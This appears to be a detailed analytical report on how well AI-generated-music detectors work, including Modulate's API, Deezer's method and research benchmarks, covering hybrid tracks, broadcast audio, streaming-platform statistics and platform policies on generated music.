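These figures don't support a firm judgment of either company. The sample included only 250 tracks each from Suno and Udio, the generators that probably matter most to customers. Liu and colleagues don't give the date of the tests or the versions of the two detectors. They consulted both companies' product pages in August 2025, so the detectors they tested may have been more than a year old when the results came out.

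### Compression, equalization and AI remixes

Musicians and distributors routinely compress finished songs to save space, adjust their bass or treble, and bring them to a standard volume. Liu and colleagues made the same kinds of changes to generated tracks and measured how many each detector then classified as human-made. Their MP3 files used 128 kilobits a second, a common setting. They raised or lowered the bass, middle or treble by 6 decibels, and set the loudness of each track to a level that major streaming services use.

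| Detector | Generated tracks missed, unaltered | After MP3 compression | After equalization | After loudness change | AI remixes missed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ResNet18+Spec | 0.0% | 0.9% | 3.1% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| ViT | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 1.7% |
| AST | 0.0% | 24.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 4.8% |
| ConvNeXt | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 12.8% |
| SpecTTTra | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 33.6% |
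| Deezer's method | 2.8% | 12.3% | 6.4% | 5.2% | 36.8% |
| Ircam Amplify | 28.9% | 63.6% | 41.6% | 41.9% | 39.6% |
| Resemble AI | 35.3% | 27.7% | 42.0% | 28.8% | 21.0% |

These changes had little effect on most of the research networks, but MP3 compression made AST miss a quarter of the generated tracks, though equalization had no effect on it. Because MP3 files are so common, a distributor choosing between these detectors might prefer ViT, despite AST's better results elsewhere.

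Processing affected Ircam Amplify much more. After MP3 compression, it missed nearly two-thirds of the generated tracks. Its score also dropped after only a change in volume, which is puzzling, though part of that drop may come from the choice of tracks. The researchers tested the commercial services on only 300 tracks for each kind of processing and didn't report how those same tracks scored before processing. The same problem probably explains why Resemble AI appears to have improved after MP3 compression.

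The last column of the table covers 30-second remixes that Liu and colleagues call "co-created" music. Thirty-one professional musicians suggested changes to human-made tracks, such as richer harmony or a dreamier atmosphere. The researchers turned these suggestions into prompts, then generated the remixes by giving the prompts and the original tracks, or similar ones, to a version of MusicGen that can imitate an example.

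SpecTTTra and Deezer's method each missed less than 3% of ordinary generated tracks but more than a third of these remixes. Liu and colleagues suggest that the human material dilutes the generator's traces. That seems doubtful, because by their description the generator produced all the audio in the remixes, so its decoder should have left traces throughout. These remixes don't combine a real singer with a generated band, so the results don't show how well detectors handle that kind of hybrid track.

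Deliberately evading detection is even easier. *The AI Music Arms Race* reports that one simple alteration fooled a commercial detector, which Dugelay and colleagues identify as Ircam Amplify.

All of these results concern generated tracks that detectors miss. Liu and colleagues didn't process the human-made tracks in the same way, so the benchmark doesn't measure whether compression or equalization makes a detector more likely to label human-made music as generated. Modulate's customers most need to know this, because its detector has known trouble with heavily processed music.

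### Newer versions of Suno

Another limitation of MUSEBENCH is that its Suno songs come from older versions (2, 3 and 3.5), while Modulate's press release mentions a test on Suno 5.5. In *Beyond Artifacts*, Han, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on 5,543 songs from eight more recent generators, including Suno v5 and v5.5.

SpecTTTra's F1 score fell from 97.0% on SONICS to 64.6% on the newer songs. CLAM, which Batra and colleagues designed to detect small mismatches between vocals and accompaniment, had a smaller drop, from 99.3% to 78.7%.

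The results for the two Suno versions were surprisingly different:

| Detector | Suno v5 songs caught | Suno v5.5 songs caught |
|---|---:|---:|
| SpecTTTra | 22.9% | 88.1% |
| CLAM | 69.6% | 94.6% |
| Sofia | 83.2% | 97.3% |

Music from Suno 5.5 was easier for all three detectors to identify than music from Suno 5, though one might expect the later version to be harder. The researchers don't explain why. A good result on Suno 5.5, the only generator that Modulate names, would therefore be poor evidence of a good result even on Suno 5.

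Han, Wen and colleagues' own detector, Sofia, is the best evidence that a detector can generalize. It passes each song through five pretrained networks: two for the voice, one for audio effects such as reverberation, and two for broader features such as rhythm and harmony. Another small network then sets how much weight each one gets for that song. Sofia was trained only on SONICS, whose newest Suno songs are from version 3.5, yet it reached an F1 score of 97.2% on the newer generators, compared with 97.4% on SONICS.

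This is impressive, but small changes to the design had large effects. A version using only one of the networks, MuQ, scored 95.3%. Adding a second, MERT, lowered the score to 87.5%, and combining all five in a simpler way gave 88.1%. Without the newer songs, the researchers would have had trouble choosing a version, because on SONICS the simpler combination scored 97.2%, practically the same as the final design. The scores for individual generators also count only missed AI songs, so they don't show whether Sofia would flag human-made music from an unfamiliar source, as ResNet18+Spec does.

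Updating Sofia took little data. With five songs from a new generator as extra training, it reached an F1 score of at least 96% on each of six recent generators. Fifty songs raised its score on Suno v5 from 80% to nearly 99%. A company that watches for new generators and updates quickly could do well without a detector that generalizes perfectly, though its customers would still be exposed between a generator's release and the next update.

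### What to expect from a detector that generalizes

Modulate says it designed its detector to work beyond any single generator. Sofia makes that goal look realistic, but the other results suggest that the detector's recall will vary a lot between generators and that an average across generators will hide the worst cases. They also suggest that unfamiliar musicians are at least as big a concern for Modulate as unfamiliar generators. If the model works as Pappas describes, its most likely flaw is the one ResNet18+Spec seems to have, which is that it catches new generators partly because it tends to flag any unfamiliar music as AI-generated.

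Modulate may have avoided wrongly flagging older recordings. The research detectors in MUSEBENCH were trained on only about 14,000 human-made tracks from two sources, and a company could collect far more, from many more studios and decades. Broader training data is the obvious remedy, and Pappas's emphasis on varied authentic audio would be a sensible way to apply it. Modulate's detector can also draw on a whole song, whereas those in MUSEBENCH worked from a single 10-second excerpt. Because of these differences, none of the error rates in MUSEBENCH can be taken as Modulate's.

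The benchmark is public, however, so anyone could run Modulate's detector on it. At the list price, testing all 5,300 hours would cost about $370, and testing only the older human-made recordings would cost about $47. A high false positive rate on those recordings would count against the detector, but a low one would be encouraging only if Modulate could confirm that it hadn't trained on the Free Music Archive. Researchers have used that archive for years, and Modulate might well have included it in its training data.

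## Experiments on part-generated tracks, short excerpts and broadcasts

Modulate's main selling point is its separate scores for vocals and instruments, which should let a customer distinguish a generated voice over a real band from a fully generated song. MUSEBENCH can't test this, because even its AI remixes consist entirely of generated audio. Several experiments from 2026 used tracks that combine real and generated audio. None included Modulate's detector, but they give a good idea of which mixtures make it hard to tell the generated parts from the real ones, and of how detectors perform when they get only a few seconds of music or a presenter talks over it.

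### One real stem and one generated stem

The study that most closely matches Modulate's two scores is *Detection of AI-Generated Stems within Hybrid Human-AI Music*, by Rigaud, Meseguer-Brocal and colleagues (2026) from Deezer's research team. They took 150 songs from a collection that stores vocals and accompaniment as separate files, or stems. They passed each stem through EnCodec to simulate a generated stem, then mixed four versions of every song: both stems original, both processed, only the vocals processed, and only the accompaniment processed.

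The researchers also mixed each version five times, changing the loudness of one stem by −12, −6, 0, +6 or +12 decibels. A 12-decibel change makes the sound wave about four times larger or smaller, while 0 keeps the original song's balance. This produced 150 × 4 × 5 = 3,000 mixes.

They first tried an ordinary detector, which searches for decoder peaks and gives one result for the whole track. It correctly classified every fully processed mix and every untouched mix. The table shows how often it flagged mixes with only one processed stem, by type of stem.

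| Change in the generated stem's loudness | Generated vocals, real accompaniment | Real vocals, generated accompaniment |
|---:|---:|---:|
| −12 dB | 12% | 97% |
| −6 dB | 31% | 99% |
| 0 dB | 55% | 99% |
| +6 dB | 79% | 99% |
| +12 dB | 89% | 100% |

At equal gain, the detector flagged 55% of the mixes with generated vocals and 99% of those with generated accompaniment. Rigaud and colleagues suggest two reasons. The detector searches between 5 and 16 kHz, where drums and cymbals usually drown out a voice. It also averages the spectrum over the whole track, and singers are silent for much of a song.

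Modulate is right that a single score isn't enough. A service that relied on this detector would treat a song with a human singer and a generated backing track as entirely AI-generated, and it would pass a real band with a generated singer as human almost half the time.

### Why separating the stems first fails

One possible remedy is to split the track into vocals and accompaniment with separation software, then run the detector on each. Rigaud and colleagues tried this with HTDemucs, an open separation program, but the detector often flagged the real part as generated. When a real singer performed over a generated accompaniment at equal gain, it flagged the separated vocals as generated in 94.7% of songs. When generated vocals were mixed with a real accompaniment, it flagged the accompaniment in 38%.

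The traces had evidently spread from one stem to the other. Separation software is trained to separate voice-like sounds from instrument-like ones. A decoder's faint, fixed tones resemble neither, so this training does little to keep them in the stem they came from, and some end up in both.

This happened in one of the songs, which had a generated voice and real accompaniment. The scores for the two separated stems rose and fell together, and both dropped to zero when the voice stopped at 177 seconds. In this song at least, the traces therefore came from the generated voice and not from HTDemucs, which has its own decoder and could have added traces itself.

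This matters for Modulate because its software also seems to separate stems, at least for live streams. If so, a generated backing track could make a real singer look synthetic. Modulate could reduce the problem by training its models on separated audio, an option that Rigaud and colleagues mention but didn't test.

### How relative loudness helps

The Deezer team's system leaves the decoder traces where they are by running the detector on the full mix, two seconds at a time. It uses the separation software only to estimate how loud each stem is in 16 frequency bands, each 1 kHz wide. A small neural network takes the detector's score and the 16 loudness ratios and estimates whether the vocals are generated. A second network does the same for the accompaniment. The system averages the estimates over the song and flags a stem if the average is above 0.5.

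To see why loudness is informative, suppose the question is whether the voice is generated:

- If the voice is much louder than the band, the score for the mix is practically a score for the voice.
- If the voice is quiet and the score is middling, the voice is probably generated. Two real stems would give a score near 0, two generated stems would give one near 1, and a generated band this loud would also push it towards 1.
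- If the voice is quiet and the score is near 1, the band is generated, but the voice could be either.
- If the voice is quiet and the score is near 0, the voice is either real or too faint for its traces to show.

With this method, the share of real singers wrongly flagged over a generated accompaniment fell from 94.7% to 26.2%, which is still about one in four. The system did better when the researchers gave it the true loudness of each stem, so some of the remaining errors come from the separation software.

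Even 26.2% may be optimistic. Rigaud and colleagues acknowledge that HTDemucs was trained to separate stems on the same collection of songs, so its loudness estimates may be worse on other music.

In the last two of the four cases above, the network outputs about 0.5, partly because the experiment, unlike real catalogues, contained equal numbers of all four kinds of mix. Suppose a service receives 20 fully generated songs for every song with a human singer over a generated backing. When the voice is quiet and the mix scores near 1, the best estimate of the probability that the voice is generated is 20 ÷ 21, or 95%. A detector that followed this estimate would label every such voice as generated, including the human ones. Rigaud and colleagues recommend tuning such a system to limit false positives and giving artists a way to appeal.

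### Drums are easy and bass is hard

Modulate gives all the instruments a single score, but they differ a lot in how easy they are to check. Garcia de la Cruz, López-Ayala and colleagues (2026), in *How Much AI Is in This Track?*, built 21,212 mixes from 240 professionally produced songs, replacing every possible combination of stems with EnCodec copies. They measured how much of each mix was generated by its share of the energy:

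AI energy ratio = energy of the generated stems ÷ energy of all the stems

Energy grows with the square of amplitude. If a generated voice has twice the amplitude of the real band behind it, the ratio of generated energy to total energy is 2² ÷ (2² + 1²), or 80%.

The researchers trained an ordinary detector that was 99.97% accurate on tracks that were entirely human-made or entirely generated. Its median score was only 0.10 on mixes where generated stems supplied 40% to 50% of the energy, and about 0.97 where they supplied more than 90%. A track that is nearly half generated can therefore score as clearly human if the detector was trained only on unmixed examples. When the researchers trained the same network to estimate the energy ratio directly, its average error fell from 29 percentage points to 8.

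The ordinary detector responded strongly to generated drums and guitar, weakly to vocals and hardly at all to bass. EnCodec left little visible trace in the bass, and real and processed vocals also differed only slightly.

*A Stem-Agnostic Approach to Hybrid AI Music Detection* (Namballa, Rigaud and Hennequin, 2026), a follow-up from Deezer, confirmed the trouble with bass. The method divided the spectrum into 32 bands and calculated, every quarter of a second, how likely each band was to contain generated sound. A neural network then compared this map with a second map showing where the chosen stem was loudest. If the two matched, the stem was probably generated. A single network could check any stem, including guitars, which it had never trained on separately.

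It worked well on vocals, drums and guitar but did no better than chance on separated bass, so the researchers dropped bass from their final tests. Most of a bass guitar's energy is below 500 Hz, where the map is least reliable, and HTDemucs discards much of the higher-frequency detail that could have helped. Piano also produced more false positives after separation.

Modulate's instrumental score is also hard to interpret when the accompaniment is itself a hybrid. If a band plays live over a generated bass line, neither "generated" nor "human-made" is correct. Namballa and colleagues faced the same ambiguity and left such groups of instruments out of their results. Modulate's documentation doesn't explain how its instrumental model handles them.

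Modulate returns `null` for windows with too little singing, which looks sensible in light of this work. When a stem was silent, the Deezer network's estimates were around 0.5, and Namballa and colleagues concluded that a system should check whether the stem is present before trusting its score.

### Modulate's opposite weakness

In the Deezer and EnCodec experiments, ordinary detectors caught generated accompaniment more easily than generated vocals. Modulate reports the reverse. Ennis wrote that its API "reliably" detects AI vocals over organic music, but described AI backing tracks under a genuine live performance as a gap.

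The two kinds of detector may be using different signals. Deezer's method needs high-frequency decoder peaks, which drums carry well. If Modulate's model relies instead on having learned how authentic audio sounds, as Pappas wrote, it may have learned more about real singers than about real drum kits, but this is only a guess.

There are more ordinary explanations too, such as the June design's failure to score instruments under singing. "Live performance" might also refer to concert recordings, in which crowd noise and echo cover the backing track. None of these experiments included that condition.

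### Clean mixes and real AI covers

Mixes made with EnCodec are an easy case in several ways. The detector was trained on the same decoder it has to detect. Nobody has equalized, compressed or mastered the mix afterwards, as a producer would. Every generated stem in a song comes from the same decoder, whereas a producer might take the voice from one service and the drums from another.

Processed stems are in one respect harder to detect than real generated music. They differ from their originals only in decoder traces, so a detector can't rely on odd phrasing or slurred lyrics to identify them.

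For *HAIM*, Go and Kim (2026) collected 2,040 AI vocal covers from YouTube, which people had made by replacing the singer of a human-made song with a cloned voice. They also had a generative model master 6,000 human-made tracks, and made another 6,000 tracks by joining human-made and generated passages end to end. The table shows the share of each group that five detectors flagged.

| Detector | Human-made tracks | AI vocal covers | AI-mastered human tracks | Joined tracks |
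|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Deezer's method | 1.7% | 69.7% | 3.7% | 92.8% |
| CLAM | 14.7% | 59.2% | 12.8% | 63.0% |
| SpecTTTra | 14.6% | 47.4% | 19.1% | 30.4% |
| MuQ-FST | 0.1% | 41.7% | 52.0% | 79.7% |
| Fusion Segment Transformer | 5.0% | 40.8% | 0.9% | 1.8% |

The detectors flagged between 41% and 70% of the covers. Deezer's method did a little better here than on the EnCodec vocals at equal gain, but it may have been detecting changes to the backing rather than the new voices. To replace a singer, the cover's creator first has to remove the original voice, probably with separation software, which could leave traces in the backing.

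MuQ-FST, Go and Kim's own network, flagged 0.1% of ordinary human-made tracks but 52% of those mastered with AI. A musician who records every note and then uses a generative mastering tool could therefore have the track flagged. AI mastering barely affected other detectors' results, so the risk depends heavily on the detector.

Go and Kim then retrained MuQ-FST to give separate verdicts on the composer, lyricist, vocalist and audio engineer. On validation tracks, it gave the covers an average AI probability of 99% for the vocalist and 1% for the composer. For the AI-mastered tracks, it attributed only the engineering to AI. It had trained on the same kinds of tracks, and one model had done all the mastering, so real catalogues would be harder to classify. Still, this is the best evidence for the idea behind Modulate's product. Separate verdicts can spare musicians a false accusation, provided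 the detector was trained on hybrid tracks. Modulate hasn't disclosed whether its detector was.

### Four seconds at a time

To measure how much accuracy short excerpts cost, the Deezer team retrained its ordinary detector on chunks of different lengths, each either fully processed or untouched:

| Chunk length | Generated chunks missed | Human-made chunks wrongly flagged |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 seconds | 0.27% | 0.025% |
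| 5 seconds | 0.31% | 0.081% |
| 2 seconds | 0.86% | 0.516% |
| 1 second | 3.14% | 2.015% |

Modulate's four-second windows fall between the second and third rows, so their length isn't a serious handicap in itself. But the false positive rate climbs quickly as excerpts get shorter, and is about 80 times higher at one second than at ten.

Small error rates also add up over the 45 windows of a three-minute song. If errors were independent, a false positive rate between 0.081% and 0.516% per window would produce at least one wrong flag in 4% to 21% of human-made songs. A day of radio contains 21,600 windows, so a station that played only human-made music would get between 17 and 111 wrong flags a day at the same rates. These figures come from clean audio and a different detector, but they support Modulate's advice against judging a song by a single window.

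Other detector designs need longer excerpts. *AI-Generated Music Detection in Broadcast Monitoring* (López-Ayala, Cabello and colleagues, 2026) tested several detectors on 0.2 to 5 seconds of music, padded with silence to five seconds. A simple convolutional network's score fell by less than ten percentage points with as little as one second of music. Two versions of SpecTTTra, which looks for longer musical patterns, fell to an F1 score of 72% with two seconds. The silence may have caused some of that drop, because the detectors weren't trained on mostly silent clips.

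Short windows do have an advantage for finding which part of a song is generated. Go and Kim slid windows of different lengths along 200 of their joined tracks and recorded where MuQ-FST's classification changed. They counted a detected boundary as correct if it fell within five seconds of a real one.

| Window length | Reported boundaries that were correct | Real boundaries found | F1 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
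| 30 seconds | 36% | 28% | 31% |
| 20 seconds | 57% | 54% | 54% |
| 10 seconds | 90% | 95% | 91% |
| 5 seconds | 67% | 98% | 76% |

Thirty-second windows blurred the sections together. Five-second windows caught nearly every boundary, but a third of the reported boundaries were false. Modulate's four-second windows would probably behave more like the five-second ones, so a developer would do better to average two or three neighbouring windows before marking a chorus as generated. The joined tracks had a brief silence at each boundary, which may have made the task easier. When the passages faded into each other instead, the F1 score for ten-second windows fell to 78%.

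### Speech over music

Modulate's documentation lists "monitoring a live broadcast or user stream" as a use for the streaming mode. Detecting AI music is much harder on television than in a streaming catalogue, because programmes use music in short bursts and people talk over it.

López-Ayala and colleagues built a dataset, AI-OpenBMAT, to measure the difference. They started with 476 human-made tracks of the kind that television producers license, and had Suno v3.5 continue each one so that the generated music matched the original in style. They then mixed both kinds of music with speech, copying the timing and loudness of real television recordings. The dataset contains 1,647 matched pairs of one-minute excerpts, or 54.9 hours of audio.

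The music passages average between four and nine seconds, which is awkward for a system that divides time into fixed four-second windows. If a passage of *L* seconds can start at any moment, the chance that it fills at least one whole window is:

(*L* − 4) ÷ 4, up to a maximum of 100%

The table applies this to the average length of each kind of passage and lists the F1 scores of the most speech-resistant version of SpecTTTra and of the simple convolutional network.

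| Type of passage | Average length | Chance of filling a four-second window | SpecTTTra | Simple network |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Music alone | 8.5 s | 100% | 88.5% | 63.1% |
| Music in the foreground | 4.2 s | 5% | 84.4% | 33% |
| Music and speech about equal | 5.9 s | 48% | 61.7% | 13.6% |
| Music in the background | 7.6 s | 90% | 54.3% | 13.4% |
| Music low in the background | 6.6 s | 65% | 47.0% | 3% |

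Over the whole dataset, the best version of SpecTTTra had an F1 score of 61.1%. The simple network scored 27.6%, down from 99.97% on the same kind of music without speech.

Speech hurts detection partly by adding energy to the spectrum, so the decoder's faint peaks no longer stand out. But this masking can't be the only cause. In a separate test, every detector lost about ten percentage points even when the music was 30 decibels louder than the speech (a thousand times the power), and speech that quiet hides very little. The detectors had probably been trained only on music and performed worse when the audio contained anything else.

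### Forty hours of real television

If unfamiliarity with speech is part of the problem, training on speech should help. A second team from the same university and BMAT, a company that monitors music on television, tested this in August. In *Assessing AI-Generated Music Detection in Real-World Broadcast Monitoring* (López-Ayala, Garcia de la Cruz and colleagues, 2026), they trained one network on clean music and an identical one mostly on music mixed with speech. They tested both on clean tracks, AI-OpenBMAT and BAMM, a new collection of 40 hours of real television, half with generated music and half with human-made.

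To assemble BAMM, the researchers searched recordings from more than 4,200 channels for tracks they had already classified as human-made or AI-generated. The human-made tracks were released between 2020 and 2022, before generators of comparable quality were available. A track counted as generated only if five detectors all agreed that its clean version was.

The second measure in the table, AUC (area under the curve), is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen generated clip higher than a randomly chosen human-made one. Guessing gives 50%.

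| Test | Clean-trained, F1 | Speech-trained, F1 | Clean-trained, AUC | Speech-trained, AUC |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Clean music | 99.2% | 99.2% | 99.8% | 99.6% |
| Simulated television | 34.2% | 66.1% | 90.9% | 92.6% |
| Real television | 18.6% | 47.2% | 70.7% | 77.5% |

Training on speech roughly doubled the F1 score on simulated television and more than doubled it on real television, but the scores were still poor. Flagging every clip in BAMM would have given an F1 score of about 67%. The networks did worse than that because they missed so much of the generated music. They generally rated human-made clips near zero, but they rated many generated clips near zero too. If every flag was correct, the speech-trained network's F1 score of 47.2% would mean that it caught only 31% of the generated music, and the clean-trained network's 18.6% would mean that it caught 10%.

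The AUC scores suggest that some of this loss is recoverable. On simulated television, the clean-trained network still ranked a generated clip above a human-made one 91% of the time, so speech had mainly pushed the scores below the threshold, and a lower threshold would catch many more generated clips. On real television, the scores of generated and human-made clips overlap too much for a lower threshold to help nearly as much. A broadcaster using Modulate's scores would at least want to choose its threshold using recordings from its own channels.

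The recordings in BAMM are also sampled only 8,000 times a second, which removes everything above 4 kHz, so Deezer's usual search between 5 and 16 kHz would find nothing. However, both networks were given audio converted to the same rate and still scored 99.2% on clean music, so the missing high frequencies can't alone explain the failure. Heavy compression, sound effects and editing probably caused much of it. Modulate accepts raw streams at 8,000 samples a second but publishes no accuracy figures for them.

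The generated half of BAMM contains only tracks that five detectors, including the clean-trained network, had recognized when clean. This selection probably inflates detectors' scores. All five detectors had learned to recognize Suno v3.5, so BAMM provides little evidence about newer generators.

Modulate may handle speech better than these networks do, because one of its three models checks for it. But a presenter talking over a generated theme tune combines a human voice with a generated backing, which is very close to the gap Ennis described at the launch. The documentation doesn't specify whether talking counts as vocals. If it does, the API could label a whole programme `ai-vocal-music` because a synthetic narrator speaks over music by a human composer.

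## What streaming services report, and what a verdict is used for

Streaming services mostly receive finished studio tracks, which are easier to check than music playing under television speech. Deezer has the longest public record of checking them. It began using its detector in January 2025 and has reported a rising number of fully AI-generated uploads since.

| Month | Generated tracks a day | Share of daily deliveries |
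|---|---:|---:|
| January 2025 | 10,000 | – |
| April 2025 | 20,000 | – |
| September 2025 | 30,000 | – |
| November 2025 | 50,000 | – |
| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39% |
| April 2026 | 75,000 | 44% |
| June 2026 | 90,000 | over 50% on peak days |

The 2025 figures come from Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify has deleted 75m+ ‘spammy tracks’* and, for November, from Pappas. The January 2026 figures come from Music Business Worldwide's *75,000 AI-generated tracks now flood Deezer daily*. Deezer announced the last two figures in *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026) and *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026).

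Between January and April 2026, the daily total implied by these shares rose by about 17,000 tracks. Flagged tracks made up 15,000 of the increase, so the number of unflagged tracks hardly changed. If the detector had begun to miss a fast-growing number of generated tracks, the number of unflagged tracks should have grown too, unless people were uploading less of their own music. This is mildly reassuring, though it covers only three months.

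Deezer's running total is hard to reconcile with its published daily figures. The company tagged 13.4 million generated tracks in 2025. By the end of August 2026 it had detected more than 42 million, according to its press release *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026). That leaves about 28.6 million for the first eight months of 2026, or 118,000 a day, well above any of the daily figures. The two totals may count different things. Deezer may also have scanned older music with an updated detector, in which case some of the 42 million are tracks it had missed the first time.

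### What the counts leave out

A detector can't count the tracks it misses. Write *N* for all deliveries, *D* for flagged tracks, *G* for tracks that really are generated, *r* for recall and *f* for the false positive rate. Then:

*D* = *rG* + *f*(*N* − *G*), so *G* = (*D* − *fN*) ÷ (*r* − *f*)

Deezer publishes *D* and the percentages needed to calculate *N*. It also says its detector misses about 2 in every 1,000 generated tracks and wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 10,000 human-made ones. The table uses April's figures and a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000. Only the recall varies.

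| Recall | Generated tracks a day | True share of deliveries | Missed each day |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 99.8% | 75,000 | 44% | 150 |
| 90% | 83,000 | 49% | 8,300 |
| 75% | 100,000 | 59% | 25,000 |
| 60% | 125,000 | 73% | 50,000 |

Deezer would have announced the same 75,000 tracks in every row. The 99.8% presumably comes from an unpublished test on labelled tracks, and recall on labelled tracks from Suno and Udio may be much higher than recall on whatever people upload. Deezer says it can learn to detect music from almost any generator if it has examples to train on, and that its system is getting better at detecting AI music without such examples. To find out how many AI tracks it misses, Deezer would have to take a random sample of unflagged tracks and establish their origin another way, such as by asking the artists for session files.

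The SAND Lab at the University of Chicago also found that close to 50% of weekly releases on services such as Spotify and Apple Music are AI-generated. This agrees with Deezer's figure, but the two estimates may not be independent. The university's article doesn't describe the sample or the method, and it says Deezer's research inspired the detector in Quicksilver, the lab's browser extension. If the lab used that detector for its estimate, the two counts could agree because both detectors miss the same tracks. The article also dates the surge to nearly half of uploads to 2024, which is hard to reconcile with the 10,000 generated tracks a day that Deezer found in January 2025. Those tracks were roughly a tenth of all uploads, if people were uploading about as much of their own music then as in 2026.

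Apple's figure is lower than Deezer's 44%. In April 2026, Oliver Schusser, a vice president at Apple Music, told *Billboard* that more than a third of monthly uploads were entirely AI-generated, according to MacRumors' *Apple Music to Label AI-Generated Songs* (2026). Apple has its own detector, so its figure may be the most independent check on Deezer's. The difference could come from different suppliers, definitions or error rates, and nobody outside the companies can tell which.

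Deezer also reports how much generated music people already have in their playlists, and here even a tiny false positive rate matters. In June, Terroy gave the share of users arriving from rival services with at least one generated track as 43%. By October it was nearly 57% of more than 53,000 newcomers, according to Wendel (2026), in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*. But suppose that someone's playlists hold 1,000 human-made tracks and the detector wrongly flags 1 in 10,000. The chance of at least one wrong flag is:

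1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

With a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, it would be 63%. So the 57% could be much too high even if the detector is excellent. The increase since June is more believable, because a constant error rate wouldn't cause a rise.

### How bots turn songs into royalties

Many streaming services pay artists from a shared pool, in proportion to their streams. Take a simplified service that has $1 million to share among 200 million streams, or half a cent each. A fraudster now adds 10 million streams using bots. The pool stays the same size, so each stream earns slightly less, and the fraudster collects:

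$1,000,000 × 10 ÷ 210 = about $47,600

That money comes out of everyone else's share. The law firm Venable (2026) says this pooling is why fake listening can divert money from legitimate creators.

Ten million streams of one unknown song would look suspicious, but spread over 10,000 songs they come to only 1,000 each. Before music generators existed, a fraudster had to obtain 10,000 recordings to do this. Reuters' *Deezer licenses AI music detection tool to French royalty agency Sacem* (2026) describes fraudsters uploading generated songs by the thousand. There is also more money to steal, since Spotify's annual payouts rose from $1 billion in 2014 to $10 billion in 2024, according to its *Fighting Impersonation, Spam, and Deception*.

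On Deezer, fraudsters' bots produced up to 85% of the streams of fully generated tracks in 2025, compared with 8% of streams across the whole catalogue. The 85% doesn't establish Deezer's conclusion that people evidently upload such tracks mainly for fraud, because it is a share of streams, not of tracks. A few thousand songs played heavily by bots could account for nearly all of the streams even if most uploaders were hobbyists with no listeners. Deezer also raises the percentage by keeping generated tracks out of recommendations, which removes many of the real listeners they might have had.

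Generated tracks get 1% to 3% of Deezer's streams. If 85% of those streams are fraudulent, fraudulent streams of generated tracks make up 0.85% to 2.55% of all streams, which is between a tenth and a third of the 8% that Deezer judges fraudulent overall. This estimate is rough because the 1% to 3% figure is from 2026 and the others are from 2025. This implies that at least two-thirds of the fraud involves tracks that Deezer's detector hasn't flagged. Some of those may be generated tracks that it missed, but fraudsters can run bots on human-made music just as easily.

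Modulate advertises its detector as a way to flag generated tracks before they dilute payouts. That could help, because a distributor that receives 500 generated songs from a new account has good reason to watch how those songs are streamed. But the sound of a song contains no evidence about who is listening to it. Deezer identifies fraud from streaming activity and withholds royalties for manipulated streams of any kind of music. A service that did this perfectly would lose nothing to bots, even without a music detector.

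On Deezer, the 15% of generated-music streams that are not fraudulent make up only 0.15% to 0.45% of all streams. Schusser put generated music at less than 0.5% of listening on Apple Music.

### What Deezer and Bandcamp do with generated tracks

Deezer uses its detector's results to label generated music for listeners. It also automatically drops flagged tracks from algorithmic recommendations and keeps them out of editorial playlists. By the end of 2026, it plans to offer a switch that hides them from search results.

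In July 2026 Deezer went further and announced that it would remove generated tracks that are used for streaming fraud or that nobody has streamed for at least six months. The second rule is reasonable if the detector is right. If it wrongly flags a track by a musician with few followers, the track loses the recommendations that might have brought in listeners, which makes it more likely to go six months without a stream and be removed. This would be rare at the stated error rate of 1 in 10,000. With about 95,000 unflagged tracks arriving each day, that rate means nine or ten mistakes a day, or around 3,500 a year, and most of those tracks will presumably get at least one play.

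Deezer says it applies its label to albums instead of single tracks to reduce errors further. Whether this works depends on its rule for labelling an album, which it hasn't published. For a ten-track album by a human band, with independent errors at 1 in 10,000, labelling the album after one flag would raise the chance of a wrong label to about 1 in 1,000. Requiring two flags would cut it to less than 1 in 2 million. Errors on the same album are unlikely to be independent, though, because the band probably used the same singer, microphone and mastering software throughout. Many of these albums must also be short, because Deezer has tagged 14 million albums and detected 42 million tracks, an average of three each. A lot of labels are therefore probably based on one or two songs.

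Bandcamp, where fans buy music directly from artists, bans music generated "wholly or in substantial part" by AI. It announced the ban on 13 January 2026, according to MusicRadar's *Musicians are more than mere producers of sound*. Users report tracks they suspect, and Bandcamp's staff review them, but the policy quoted in Chaoszine's *Bandcamp bans AI-generated music and distances itself from streaming platforms* also lets the company remove music "on suspicion of being AI generated". The quoted policy mentions no detector or standard of proof. A detector might make such decisions more consistent, but it could also make a weak suspicion look like a measurement, which would be harder for a musician to dispute.

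### Declarations at Apple and identities at Spotify

Apple made its Transparency Tags optional when it launched them on 4 March 2026, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Apple Music launches AI transparency tags*. In August, it told labels and distributors that they would have to tag anything in which AI created "a material portion of the content". It also planned to show listeners the tags as "Made With AI" labels later in the year, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Apple Music to slap AI labels on Suno tracks*.

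A distributor could use Modulate's API to check these declarations for recordings, but not for artwork or compositions. No score in the API's reply corresponds to Apple's "material portion", so someone at the distributor would have to decide whether, for example, a generated voice singing for 30 seconds of a four-minute song counts as material.

Spotify separates how an artist made a song from who the artist is. Its AI Credits let artists describe how they used AI, and artists submit tens of thousands of these credits a day. In August 2026 Spotify announced a different label, the AI Persona badge, for profiles whose name and imagery present a realistic person who doesn't exist. By default, Spotify keeps such profiles out of its recommendations, although listeners who follow them may still see their music there.

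The badge followed a public embarrassment in 2025, when the Velvet Sundown, an AI project posing as a human band, gained millions of streams within weeks and appeared in Spotify's personalised playlists, according to Michigan Public's *Spotify will now label AI creators posing as human artists*. Both the band and the music were artificial, but one can be artificial without the other. A real person who uploads Suno songs under their own name and photograph shouldn't get the badge, while a producer who makes every sound by hand but uses a generated portrait as their public face could. Modulate's verdict would be of little help in either case, since Spotify says the badge isn't about how the music was made.

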